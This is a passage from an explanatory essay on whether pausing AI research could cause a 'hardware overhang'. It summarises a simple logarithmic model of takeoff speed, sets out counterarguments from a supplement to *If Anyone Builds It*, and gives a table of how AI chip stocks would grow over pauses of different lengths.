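These are upper limits, because other research and hardware purchases continue during a delay. Noticing problems in time also matters more at the faster pace. OpenAI took a week to trace the July attack, and at the faster pace that week would bring as much progress as ten weeks do at the ordinary pace. A company that adds hardware every few days would add more before it understood the effects of the previous addition.

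### Hardware that piles up during a pause

Caution might create the jump it is supposed to prevent. If developers stop improving AI while factories keep making chips, a large stock of hardware will be waiting when they start again.

*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* works this out with a simple formula:

capability = log(investment) + log(hardware efficiency) + log(software efficiency)

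The logarithms are to base 10, and takeoff starts when the total reaches 36. If a pause mainly holds back software, takeoff starts only once more investment or better hardware makes up the difference. For example, suppose takeoff would normally start with 30 points from investment and hardware and 6 from software. If a pause leaves software at 4, takeoff starts when investment and hardware reach 32. The world then has 100 times as much computing power as it would have had at takeoff without the pause, and developers still have two points of software progress to find.

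In the model, AI researchers are assumed to find those missing improvements quickly once takeoff begins. As in the earlier estimates, a cluster a hundred times as large can run ten times as many copies of the largest model it can train. The author assumes that research output grows with the square root of the number of copies, so output becomes about 3.2 times as large. AI researchers therefore use up the remaining software improvements at a speed that grows with the fourth root of investment.

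In the main example, spending grows faster before takeoff and uses up the room for further investment at three times the usual rate. The maximum speed of takeoff rises from 25.5 to 28 orders of magnitude of effective compute a year if the formula leaves out the extra copies, and from 24 to 52 if it includes them. A slowdown in software should have a similar effect, because either change results in more hardware running when takeoff begins.

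The author set several of the inputs arbitrarily, calls these speeds illustrative, and says the 33-hour project may be wrong in important ways. Only the direction of the effect is worth taking seriously. The model also leaves out the extra time that a pause would give people for safety research, which is the main reason to pause. A commenter objected that the model treats the room for more spending as fixed, even though the world's stock of AI chips keeps growing, and therefore underestimates the benefits of using the chips early.

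The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* replies that racing ahead would not remove the overhang, because the end of a training run may free a large amount of hardware anyway. It adds that gradual progress can still be too fast to adapt to, as it was for other animals when humans evolved and later industrialised. It also argues that encountering ever smarter AIs as fast as possible is a poor way to learn how to build safe ones. It notes that Sam Altman used the overhang argument in 2023 to justify moving quickly, then rushed to build far more computing hardware, which makes any later overhang larger.

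How much hardware piles up depends on the length of the pause. If the world's stock of AI chips kept growing 3.3-fold a year, the increase would be:

| Length of pause | Chips at the end, compared with the start |
|---|---|
| 11 days | 1.04 times |
| Six weeks | 1.15 times |
| One year | 3.3 times |
| Two years | 11 times |
| Five years | about 390 times |

The pauses of 2026 were far too short to matter in this way. In the one-gigawatt example, a company could go from a thousand copies to nearly three million on the day training ended, even without a pause, so another 15 per cent would make little difference. A five-year halt could matter more, but chip production would probably not keep growing 3.3-fold a year if nobody could train better models to run on the chips. Governments could also limit chip production as part of the same agreement. Amodei's proposal would not do this, because he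 prefers limits based on models' abilities over caps on computing power.

Extra hardware also has to be switched on before it can cause a jump. After a long pause, a single developer, or a group bound by an enforceable agreement, could bring the accumulated chips into use gradually, quadrupling the number running at each step and testing as they went. Rivals who all resumed on the same day without such an agreement would have a strong reason to use all their chips at once.

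The backfire argument is therefore strongest for a long pause that stops work on software but not chip production, produces little useful safety research, and ends in a race. The reply from *If Anyone Builds It* is right if current methods are far from making a powerful AI safe, because a slower takeoff would then end just as badly, and only the time gained by pausing could help. The reply is also right about short pauses, since most of the hardware that could cause a jump is already in the training clusters.

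One suggestion in the backfire model might reduce the danger without a pause. Developers could reach a new ability early by combining many runs of a weaker model in an elaborate and expensive way. In the model's example, developers would otherwise first run AI researchers in 2030, and would have 10,000 of them. The early method lets them start in 2029, but each AI researcher costs a thousand times as much, so they can run only 10. They would have a year to study the ability before they could copy it on a large scale, provided that nobody found a much cheaper way to run it in the meantime.
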